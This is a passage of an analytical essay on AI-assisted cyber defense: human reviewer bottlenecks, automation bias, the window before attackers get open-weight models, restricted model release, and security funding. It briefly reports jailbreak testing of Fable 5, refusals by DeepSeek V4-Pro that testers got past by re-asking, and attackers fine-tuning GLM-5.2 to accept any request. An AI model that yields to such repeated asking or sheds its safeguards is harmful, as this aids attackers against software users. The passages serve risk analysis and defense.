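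In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, paying participants for right answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance but didn't eliminate the problem.

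On these figures, AI advice raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 38% of the time, so a good model is well worth consulting. But its wrong answers become more dangerous, because the person who should catch them is less likely to notice them.

The participants were not professional reviewers, but experts make the same mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Physicians who received ordinary ChatGPT advice on six written cases scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't stop the bad advice from lowering scores.

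People can also overlook a problem because the AI hasn't flagged it. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten British specialists read mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Suppose an AI misses 20 of 100 cancers. A reader who catches 71% of those 20 leaves about 6 undetected, while one who catches 39% leaves about 12. Using the AI makes readers more likely to miss the same cancers it does, which defeats much of the purpose of a second check.

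The British result doesn't contradict the Swedish trial, because the British study deliberately included many AI errors. In real screening, the help from a good AI may outweigh the harm from trusting it too much. But a defender may care more about one disastrous miss than about average accuracy.

There is also evidence that human involvement can make results worse. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with the help of GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial involved only 50 physicians and six written cases, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, a person who can't tell when the AI is right may overrule correct answers, so adding a human check doesn't always help.

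Organizations can plant known errors in the AI's output to test whether their reviewers really check it. A security firm could mix ten false reports into each week's work and count how many its analysts reject. It could also have analysts record their own view before they see the AI's. Both methods use up some of the time that AI was meant to save.

### How far AI can take over each human input

The objection is strongest for reviewers and weakest for institutional decisions.

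| Human input | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Replace them for results with a mechanical test, and reduce their work elsewhere | Confirm what each test covers, and sample what the AI has approved |
| Domain experts | Reduce their work where an experiment or proof can settle the answer, and otherwise assist | Choose the right question, and judge what the answer means |
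| Trusted staff | Reduce the number who must read secret material | Decide what the AI may see, and handle what it finds |
| Institutional decisions | Assist, unless the institution lets the AI decide | Set the rules and take responsibility |

In the production function described earlier, each of these inputs would have its own ρ. ρ may already be above zero for reproducing crashes, where computing power can replace any number of analysts, but it is probably well below zero for deciding whether to shut down a hospital's computers for an afternoon.

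AI could quickly get better at reviewing, but clearing Anthropic's whole queue would mostly move the backlog to open-source maintainers. AI can also write and test more of the patches, though a maintainer who doesn't trust the tests will still want to read the code.

Machine-checked proofs can save experts a great deal of work, as they did for the lattice panel. Where an answer can't be tested, as in much of AI safety research, an AI reviewer's approval is only another opinion, possibly with the same blind spots as the work under review.

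AI can greatly reduce how much cleared staff have to read. Suppose an agency has 1,000 classified reports that each take four hours to check. If an AI system running on the agency's secure computers narrows these to 100 that need a person, cleared staff spend 400 hours instead of 4,000. But the system has processed all 1,000 reports, so an intruder who took control of it could learn more than any one analyst knows. The agency would need fewer trusted readers but would also need trusted engineers to secure and test the system.

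## What changes when the AI labor arrives late

AI may eventually learn to do much of the checking, but defenders need that help before attackers have the same AI. The defensive window is the time between defenders getting a strong capability and attackers getting an equivalent one. If the window is short, the argument goes like this:

1. The most useful defensive AI arrives shortly before attackers have its equal.
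2. Reviewers, experts, trusted staff and decision capacity take longer to build up than the window lasts.
3. AI can't replace them within the window.
4. Much of the late AI labor therefore goes unused unless these inputs already exist.

### How long the window lasts

The best measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which compares closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker can use a downloaded model without anyone's permission, so the time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a reasonable estimate of the window.

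AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

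Mythos Preview was a bigger jump than usual, and AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If open models stay four to seven months behind the trend, they should match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after April 2026. In June, Anthropic similarly forecast that many rivals would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

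An open model caught up much sooner at finding flaws. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

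The window for finding flaws therefore lasted about 20 weeks. The window for building attacks may still be open. However, Anthropic concluded in September that GLM-5.3 had "Mythos-class" hacking abilities, according to Ahmed (2026), *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making a free rival look dangerous.

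| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders only | 0 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone with safeguards | 9 |
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 for download | 10 |
| Late August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 for download | 20 |
| December 6 | An average Top Secret application begun on April 7 would finish | 35 |

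Some open models don't keep up with the frontier, but attackers need only one good model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, found that the Chinese model, released in July, was well below the frontier.

Skeptics doubt that the date matters much. According to Epoch AI, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. But Epoch's own review found Mythos well ahead at building attacks. It also found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear, because spending on the search rose along with the number of discoveries.

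A better objection is that defenders don't have to wait for the strongest model. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. Customers using one of these models, Opus 4.7, through Claude Security fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company that had started using such tools in 2025 could have had reviewers in place before Mythos appeared.

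AI labs also have some control over how late automated safety work arrives, because they decide how much computing power goes to safety research and how much to making AI more capable. In AI safety, the danger comes from more capable AI systems rather than criminals, so Forethought's hope of automating safety research early enough depends on how soon AI automates research on making AI more capable.

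### The window calculation

Suppose the window lasts *T* weeks. Existing reviewers supply *H₀* hours a week, and new ones would add *ΔH* hours a week after a lead time of *L* weeks. Each item takes *h* hours to check. If hiring starts when the window opens, the number of items people can check before it closes is

usable output = [T × H₀ + max(0, T − L) × ΔH] / h

where max means the larger of the two numbers.

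In a 26-week window, which is within AISI's range, ten reviewers working 40 hours a week at four hours per item can check 2,600 items. With a lead time of 35 weeks, the average for a Top Secret clearance, hiring ten more when the window opens adds nothing, because they would start nine weeks after it closed. If the employer had begun hiring 20 weeks earlier, the new reviewers would have 11 weeks to work and could check another 1,100 items.

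The first nine weeks of extra notice add no checks. Each further week adds 100, until the new staff are ready on the day the window opens.

The result depends heavily on how long the window is.

| Length of window | Checked by existing staff | Added if hiring starts as the window opens | Added if hiring starts 20 weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 2,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 26 weeks | 2,600 | 0 | 1,100 |
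| 52 weeks | 5,200 | 1,700 | 3,700 |

Even late hiring is worthwhile if attackers need a year to match Mythos at building attacks, but if the window closed when GLM-5.3 came out, it was too short for any job with a 35-week lead time.

If AI produces 1,000 candidates a week, the existing staff check 10% of them in any of these windows. With a 26-week window, hiring 20 weeks early raises the share to 14%, and having all twenty reviewers ready at the start raises it to 20%, so most of the AI labor goes unused in every case.

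However, the loss may be smaller than "unused" implies, because reviewers who take the most serious candidates first may get much of the benefit from a small share of them. The formula also leaves out everything people check after the window closes. Those later checks still matter, since an attacker in week 40 can't use a flaw that was fixed in week 30.

### Which people take longer than the window

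Security clearances are the best example of a lead time longer than the window. The December 6 date is based on the 243-day average that ClearanceJobs reported for contractors, and it falls about 14 weeks after attackers could download GLM-5.3. The application would still take until October 29 using the Performance Accountability Council's lower figure of 205 days, which leaves out the slowest cases.

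An average lead time doesn't show that some applicants get through quickly. Suppose five of ten new reviewers take 20 weeks and the other five take 50, which also averages 35. In a 26-week window, the faster five have six weeks to work and check 300 items, but the formula gives zero if it uses the average lead time.

Some people can also start early, after a preliminary check. If this saved a Top Secret reviewer 132 days, the 2025 average, the lead time would fall to about 16 weeks, leaving 10 weeks of the window. This estimate is optimistic for secret work, because many of the people counted in that average had jobs without classified access.

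Checking flaws in open-source software needs no clearance, so a company with money should be able to expand that work much faster. But Anthropic's outside firms don't seem to have sped up, despite an enormous backlog. Skilled reviewers may be hard to find even when they don't need clearance. Anthropic may also have seen little point in buying more reviews while maintainers were asking it to slow down.

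Maintainers' knowledge of their own code is harder to build up than either. An experienced programmer who joined a project in April might still need help from the existing maintainers in October. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would fix about 600 of Anthropic's findings in a 26-week window, even if the model found many more.

### Whether AI can fill the gap in time

AI can help within the window without replacing reviewers, by reducing *h*, the time each check takes. A new tool may be ready to use within days. If a tool arrives halfway through the 26 weeks and cuts a check from four hours to one, ten reviewers get through 6,500 items instead of 2,600. Twenty reviewers without the tool would get through 5,200.

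The models also improve while defenders wait. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in 26 weeks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. Skill at hacking should help a model reproduce an attack or test a patch, but it doesn't make the model good at judging which flaws matter to users.

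Glasswing's partners used Mythos to write patches within its first two months, and to catch flaws before releasing new software. This saved human time early enough to be useful, mainly for organizations that own their code and can approve their own changes.

Replacing human review in Anthropic's open-source program took longer. OSS Scanner launched on October 8, 26 weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview, and it left the checking to maintainers. AI reviewers didn't remove the shortage of human reviewers in this window, though they may do better in the next.

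A tool helps even less when what is missing is the authority to act. A hospital that requires a manager's approval for every restart could change that rule in an afternoon, but it would first have to decide how much it trusts the AI's tests.

### What attackers need

Attackers seem to escape most of these limits. A criminal who finds a flaw doesn't have to report it, wait for a maintainer or check that the attack leaves other programs working. Mistakes also matter less, since an attack that fails on one server may work on the next.

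The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models have removed the last thing that seriously slowed attackers down. An attacker can train GLM-5.2 to accept any request and run it privately on eight high-end Nvidia chips. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. Even if only one DeepSeek run in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost about $120 in computing.

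But attackers have bottlenecks too. They need to find a victim that runs the vulnerable software, get in without setting off an alarm and make money from what they find. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-run company. Attackers who fear losing access to a valuable network also have a reason to check the AI's work.

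AI can help with these steps as well, though someone still has to collect any ransom without getting caught. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes a criminal who used Claude in 2025 to break into networks, choose which data to steal, decide how much to demand and write the extortion emails. In the essay, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron expect the most skilled attackers to keep an edge for now, while AI gives average criminals abilities that used to be rare.

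The public record of attacks is reassuring so far. By November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on only two of them. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated.

The count may be low partly because Anthropic had made public only 7,349 of its 37,966 findings. If attackers were using an unpublished one, it probably wouldn't be on VulnCheck's list. Victims may also take months to notice an intrusion, or never find out which flaw let the attacker in. The low count may also be partly a success for the defenders, because Anthropic normally waits for a patch before publishing, so attackers had little chance to use most of these flaws before a fix existed.

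A list of flaws that defenders found is also weak evidence about the flaws that attackers discovered with their own AI. A rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws after the release of GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 would be better evidence.

Releasing a patch can help attackers by revealing where the old code was weak. AI can help them turn that clue into an attack, as some did within hours with the PHP flaws. Anthropic's security researchers point out that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched. If AI helps maintainers release more patches but users install them no faster, more unpatched machines will have publicly known flaws, which can put some users in more danger than if nobody had found the flaws.

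### What restricted release adds

Developers can give defenders more time by limiting who may use a new model. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, calls this approach differential access.

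Safeguards then extended the window when Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general release. According to Anthropic, it routes requests about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior, and found none, though AISI made some progress toward one in a short test.

Without those safeguards, attackers would have had a Mythos-class model after nine weeks. They had to wait about 11 weeks longer for GLM-5.3. In the example with ten reviewers, 11 extra weeks give the reviewers time for 1,100 more checks, as many as the employer gained by hiring ten more people 20 weeks early.

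The extra time ends when any capable developer releases an equivalent model without effective restrictions. SecureWorld's *Alert* stresses that Anthropic or a regulator can switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Safeguards inside an open model are also weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by asking again. Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3 gave defenders two extra weeks.

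Anthropic also tries to block distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. If this works, it could slow the rivals whose releases end the window.

Switching off a model can hurt defenders too. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26. Defenders who had moved to the new model lost it for at least two weeks of a 20-week window.

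Restricted release mainly helps those who get access. An organization that joined Glasswing on June 2 had about 12 weeks before the GLM-5.3 release, compared with 20 for the first partners. A small security firm that first got a Mythos model in October, through the Cyber Verification Program, had no head start of its own because attackers could already download GLM-5.3, although it may have benefited from patches that the partners produced.

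### Several projects that need the same people

Defensive projects may each look feasible but together need more people than exist. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Some of those projects' maintainers are probably also getting reports from Anthropic.

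Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week for security reports and each report takes four hours, so the maintainer can handle 2.5 a week. Two AI companies each send two reports a week. Either company alone would be within the limit, but together they send four, so the queue grows by 1.5 reports a week and reaches 39 after 26 weeks. Neither company can see this from its own figures, so they would have to share their plans or let the maintainer set a limit for all senders.

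Lengthening the window also takes skilled people. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It later promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers and to have a team watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. The company doesn't say what the other teams had to postpone, but people who can break a model's safeguards could often do other useful security work.

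This can be a good trade. If two of the ten reviewers in the example move to safeguards, the other eight can check 80 items a week instead of 100. They need 32.5 weeks to check the original 2,600 items, so the move is worthwhile if it lengthens the window by more than 6.5 weeks. The 11 weeks between Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 would have been enough. If a rival had released an open model two weeks after Fable 5, however, most of the effort would have been wasted.

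Hiring from another defender can make a lead time look much shorter than it is. ClearanceJobs says contractors compete aggressively for cleared workers, and the government has seen more demand for initial investigations since February. If a contractor hires a cleared cryptographer from a competitor, the new employee may be ready within days. But the competitor then has to wait for a new clearance to replace the cryptographer, unless it hires from yet another defender.

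## Whether early investment relieves the shortages

Hiring a cleared cryptographer away from another defender only moves the shortage to that defender. Reducing it requires training, vetting or freeing up people who weren't already doing the work, which often takes longer than a window of a few months. So defenders must either spend before they know exactly what they will need, or wait and hope that better AI makes the spending unnecessary.

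### The case for building now

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue that people have some control over when useful AI tools arrive. Outside effort may bring a profitable tool forward by only a few weeks or months, since companies build such tools soon after they become possible, but it might bring forward a tool with few paying customers by years. Even a short speedup can matter if it lets defenders use a new ability before attackers have it.

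Obstacles outside the AI itself often cause most of the delay. A model may be good enough to help a health agency before the agency has a usable interface, a way to keep patient records private, or staff who trust the results. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend removing such barriers before the model is ready. They also advise organizations to make their own work easier to automate, for example by using standard templates and collecting examples of good work. A security team could start by recording why it accepted or rejected each report, then later use those records to test an AI reviewer.

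Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, observed that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest models available to the public. If an agency needs nine months to approve a new AI system and attackers catch up in six, the agency gets no head start. If it settles the contract terms and privacy rules in advance and then needs only two weeks per model, it gets a head start of more than five months.

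Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want people to plan for "abundant cognition", a world in which AI can do so much thinking that previously impractical defenses become possible. One example is a contact-tracing app that works out detailed advice for each user. Health officials could approve the app's method once instead of reading millions of messages. Software patches need more human review because maintainers usually have to approve each one. Early planning should therefore favor defenses in which one human decision covers a large amount of AI output.

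A hospital, for example, can do much of the preparation for using AI without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying attackers' AI may require agreement among many developers. The argument for early investment is most convincing for cheap preparation, because it doesn't include measurements of how much time more expensive preparation would save.

### The case for waiting

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that AI will soon make some current work obsolete, and that waiting to have such work done cheaply later can be sensible. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson go further in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early-stage research. They argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They reason that a donor's investments might have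 grown 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI that truly replaces human labor would remove the hiring bottleneck.

For example, at $100 an hour and four hours per check, $100,000 pays for 250 human checks today. If AI cuts the price of a check from $400 to $40 within a few years, the same money will buy 2,500. If the money has also grown tenfold, it will buy 25,000. Waiting is then far better, unless the first 250 checks prevent much more harm than the later ones, which they might if attackers can already find the same flaws.

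Money spent early can also go to the wrong thing. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this problem nearsightedness, because people can't see distant threats clearly. He thought specific research done at that time might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. For example, a donor who read in May that human triage was Project Glasswing's bottleneck and paid for more reviewers would mostly have lengthened the queue of confirmed flaws waiting for maintainers.

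Ord still favored early spending on education, on general-purpose resources such as money and influence, and on attracting more people to the work. He expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. A nearer danger weakens his case for waiting, because defenders can see more clearly what they need, but it also weakens his case for early investment, because growth has less time to compound. A movement that grows by 30% a year is almost 14 times as large after ten years but only 1.3 times as large after one.

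Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) is a reply to MacAskill from an organization that funds charitable projects. It says a draft of his suggested that large donors might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and it recommends 30% to 50%. New organizations need time to find out what works and to earn trust. Waiting may also buy less influence than it seems to. In Manifund's example, a $1 billion gift now would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will have grown too, and the gift will be 1% of the $1 trillion given that year.

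MacAskill has a related worry that his own argument might fail if giving away large sums well depends on real-world lessons that donors have to learn one after another, because no amount of AI labor could then shorten the process. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reasonably suggest preparing now for problems that will arrive before AI can help solve them, and for those where the chance to act will disappear before then. Software security is one such problem, because attackers can already download models that are good at finding flaws. Defenses against nanotechnology can mostly wait, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to arrive late.

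Whether to make a single investment depends on the chance that AI will make it redundant. Suppose training ten reviewers costs $1 million, and they would prevent $5 million of harm if AI can't do their work by the time they are ready. The training is worthwhile unless the chance that AI can do the work by then is above 80%. If redundant reviewers could still do other work worth $500,000, the threshold rises to about 89%. People with broad skills are therefore a safer investment than people who can only reproduce crashes.

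### Adding people

The quickest way to add human labor is to pay people who already know the work. The Drupal Association has done this for Drupal, a free system for building websites, with a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security. It announced the grant on May 19, 2026, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Secures Alpha-Omega Grant for AI-Era Security Work* (2026). On July 24, the association published an account of the first six weeks of work.

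*Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, by Farriss, explains why the association didn't hire one full-time engineer. Engineers at Drupal can't approve their own fixes, and a new engineer would probably have produced findings faster than volunteers could review them. The grant instead pays several people part-time, including one who writes fixes and two reviewers from the existing security team.

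The team resolved ten security issues in six weeks, having promised in its proposal to resolve at least eight in six months. This is the best measured result of any recent grant for open-source security, but the target may have been cautious, and nobody knows how many of the ten the volunteers would have resolved anyway. The team also filed more than 30 issues, so it may have added more work to the queue than it removed. Alpha-Omega later reported that the initiative had managed 256 AI-assisted advisories in five months, or about 12 a week, but "managing" an advisory could mean anything from rejecting a report to publishing a fix.

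Grants can start quickly when the funder keeps the application simple. In one competition run by Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, the chosen projects started work less than two months after the application deadline.

Training is another way to add capacity. GitHub launched a training fund in November 2024. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* covers the first 71 projects, *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) covers another 67, and *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* covers the latest group. Each project in that group gets $6,000 during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two check-ins, six and twelve months into the program. At $100 an hour, the full $10,000 would pay for 100 hours of work.

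GitHub says it ties the money to verified improvements. Some projects describe specific changes. For example, Pillow, an image library, now has a plan for responding to security incidents and a description of the threats it faces. But GitHub's account of the latest group has no count of flaws fixed or hours saved, and its main evidence is praise from the maintainers GitHub paid.

### Reserves of experts

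The European Union has bought expert time in advance. *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a €36 million program that helps member states and EU institutions respond to major attacks, with staff from private security firms. The law behind it came into force in February 2025, and by late August the European Commission had signed the agreement for ENISA to run it, according to the Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). If an expert costs €1,500 a day, €36 million would buy 24,000 days, or about 110 people for a year.

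The Reserve doesn't train anyone, so it adds to the supply of experts only if firms hire more staff to meet their commitments. Its main benefit is speed, because ENISA has already chosen the firms and checked who owns them, which it would otherwise have to do during a crisis. Governments can also convert unused help into preventive work.

The European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine gained access to the Reserve in June 2026. Neither the Commission's announcements nor ENISA's description covers how many incidents the Reserve has handled or how much faster victims recovered. The Reserve mainly helps after an attack, so it does little for a maintainer with a hundred unread reports.

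### Vetting people before an emergency

A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, so starting early can decide whether new reviewers are ready before the defensive window closes. The main obstacle in the US is the rule that stops contractors from clearing more staff than they currently need. The government could make an exception for a limited reserve of reviewers and experts.

A reserve of cleared people would still take up officials' time after the first investigation. At the current rate, continuous vetting of 1,000 reservists would produce about 45 alerts a year for officials to look into. The reservists would also increase the risk of a leak if they all had access to secrets while they waited. The government could avoid most of that risk by clearing them now but giving them no access to secrets until it needs them.

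Expert panels also work faster if they exist before the emergency, as the assessment of the lattice attack showed. Keeping 20 cryptographers available for one day a month at $2,000 a day would cost a government $480,000 a year. In quiet months, they could practice on older results whose errors are already known. Better AI would change what the panel does, but someone would still have to judge whether a correct theorem threatens a system in use.

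### Deciding in advance

Emergency rules are among the cheapest investments. A hospital could decide today that if attackers are using a flaw and the patch passes its tests on a spare server, the engineer on duty may install it without calling a manager. Managers would still be responsible for the rule, but they would make it before an emergency, when they have time to ask doctors which systems must never restart during surgery.

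Such a rule becomes more valuable as AI finds more flaws. If managers and engineers spend 40 hours agreeing on it and it saves two hours of meetings per urgent patch, the time saved equals the time spent after 20 patches. That takes four years at five urgent patches a year, but less than five months at 50. This estimate leaves out the larger benefit of closing flaws sooner.

MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that governments agree in advance on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labor of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, officials could watch a series of small changes without ever agreeing that they faced an emergency. But such a sign is hard to measure, since a company could honestly disagree with a regulator about whether AI does 45% or 55% of its research.

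A rule can also become outdated. Tests that are good enough for a human-written patch in 2026 may miss a new kind of mistake in AI-written patches a year later. An expiry date would force the institution to review the rule, though this would take a little more of the managers' time.

### Needing less review

Defenders can also reduce the number of things people have to check. A programming language that prevents common memory errors removes a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has found yet. Basic controls can limit what an attacker reaches, whichever flaw they used. If a hospital keeps its drug-dose system on a separate network, an attacker who breaks into the reception computers can't easily reach it.

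One change to a website where programmers download shared components can also protect many projects without any of their maintainers reading a report. Developers often prove their identity to such a site with an access token, a kind of password that may work for months after a thief steals it. The Open VSX registry now offers "trusted publishing", which replaces these tokens with short-lived credentials. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* says the project spent $1.75 million in 2025 strengthening such sites.

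Documentation can reduce review work with even less effort. Alpha-Omega says that describing a program's intended use can drastically cut the number of poor AI-written reports. If a project states that only a trusted administrator can edit its settings file, a scanner should be less likely to report that a malicious administrator could crash the program. Writing this down may take an afternoon, and AI scanners should use it more effectively as they improve.

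The case for waiting is strongest for rewriting old software, because the work takes people years and AI is quickly reducing the effort required. Spending five years rewriting a library by hand would be wasteful if an AI system could do it next year and prove that the new version behaves like the old one. Choosing a safer language for new software, however, takes little effort now and avoids a later rewrite.

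The table compares these investments. The times for rules and safer design are rough estimates.

| Investment | Time before it helps | Known cost | Value if AI improves faster than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying existing reviewers and maintainers | About nine weeks at Drupal | Not published for Drupal | High while people must approve fixes |
| Training project teams | Three weeks, with a year of follow-up | $10,000 per project | Depends on how general the skills are |
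| Reserving outside experts | At least six months to set up | €36 million in the EU | Moderate, since they can switch to prevention |
| Vetting staff early | Eight months for Top Secret | Not published | High for those who supervise AI, lower for extra readers |
| Agreeing on rules in advance | Days to months | Mostly staff time | Rises with the number of findings |
| Safer design and basic controls | Weeks for a control, years for a rewrite | $1.75 million for download sites in 2025 | High, though rewriting gets cheaper |

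### What the large funds have bought

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and a sister organization, OpenSSF, manage the money. Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before the same abilities become common among attackers, and to prepare at least 100,000 maintainers to use AI.

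These goals are very ambitious for the budget. Split among 10,000 projects, $12.5 million is $1,250 each, enough for about 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. Alpha-Omega had previously made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, an average of roughly $290,000. At that average, the new money would pay for about 43 grants. It can reach thousands of projects only through shared tools and guidance, and maintainers would still have to approve the fixes.

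Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams. He hoped that OpenSSF would help maintainers process the reports they receive. The funders have not yet published results for the $12.5 million as a whole. Drupal's grant came from Alpha-Omega, but its report doesn't say whether the money was part of this sum.

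Anthropic has put much more into AI usage than into human labor. It says that in April it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in direct donations. In August it added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organizations that help open-source projects. The fund covers patching, automating scans and fixes in ways that other projects can copy, and designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants. Its announcement names no recipients and came too early to report results.

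Credits don't give maintainers an income, but they may save them time. Each report takes less human work if a project uses its credits to remove duplicates or test patches, but the queue grows if it uses them for more scanning. Zemlin (2026) reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that Kroah-Hartman, at first a skeptic, came to call some AI-written patches "pretty good". Drupal's team combined paid reviewers with AI tools from Anthropic, which looks better than using either alone.

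Public money has also gone into research, with the US National Science Foundation awarding up to $12 million to eight teams working on open-source security, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Launches $12M Safe-OSE Initiative, Funds 8 Projects*. The research may produce useful tools, but it isn't meant to clear this year's reports.

Maintainers patched many more of Anthropic's findings between May and November, but the totals don't separate projects with grants from projects without them. When more projects qualify than funders can afford to support, funders could choose among them by lottery and measure the grants' effect by comparing how long winners and losers take to fix serious flaws. The losers could get the next round of grants.

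### When the next bottleneck appears

A common objection to this spending is that relieving one shortage exposes another. After clearance investigations became faster, for instance, cases piled up waiting for a decision. At Drupal, the constraint has shifted toward intake and review as AI-assisted reports have increased, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative* (2026).

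The objection holds for grants that pay for only one stage. Suppose a project's reviewers can confirm 25 flaws a week, its maintainers can fix 20 and its users can install 22 fixes. Doubling the maintainers' capacity raises installed fixes by only 10%, from 20 to 22 a week, while raising the capacity of all three stages by a quarter raises installed fixes to 25.

Farriss draws the same lesson from an earlier Drupal program, which found that a funder has to support the whole process. A funder also has to be able to change the plan. Drupal had expected its main task to be finding and fixing flaws, but six weeks later it was more interested in improving how reports arrive. Its team wants AI to sort reports, remove duplicates and check that each includes enough detail before a person reads it. A grant that paid only for a fixed number of patches would have made that change harder.

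### When people leave or lose practice

People trained early may leave before they are needed. If a fifth of a 20-person team leaves each year and nobody replaces them, about ten are left after three years. Those who stay may also forget how to handle an emergency if none occurs. A reserve that was adequate when it was trained could therefore fail when a government calls on it.

Regular work is the best remedy. ENISA (2025) allows governments to turn unused expert days into preparedness services, which gives the Reserve's staff work between attacks. GitHub's later payments give projects a reason to keep up their security work for at least a year. Defenders don't always lose when staff change jobs. A reviewer who moves from a bank to an open-source project still helps defenders, although the bank has paid for training that benefits someone else.

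Short grants do less to relieve the shortages. Drupal's grant lasts six months, and Farriss says the roles need durable funding that the community controls. When the money ends, the two reviewers may go back to volunteering in their spare time. The team is therefore also building things that will outlast the grant, such as AI tools that have sorted about 40,000 old security emails by type of flaw. The tools run on the team's own computers, which keeps sensitive reports private.

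### Trust and judgment

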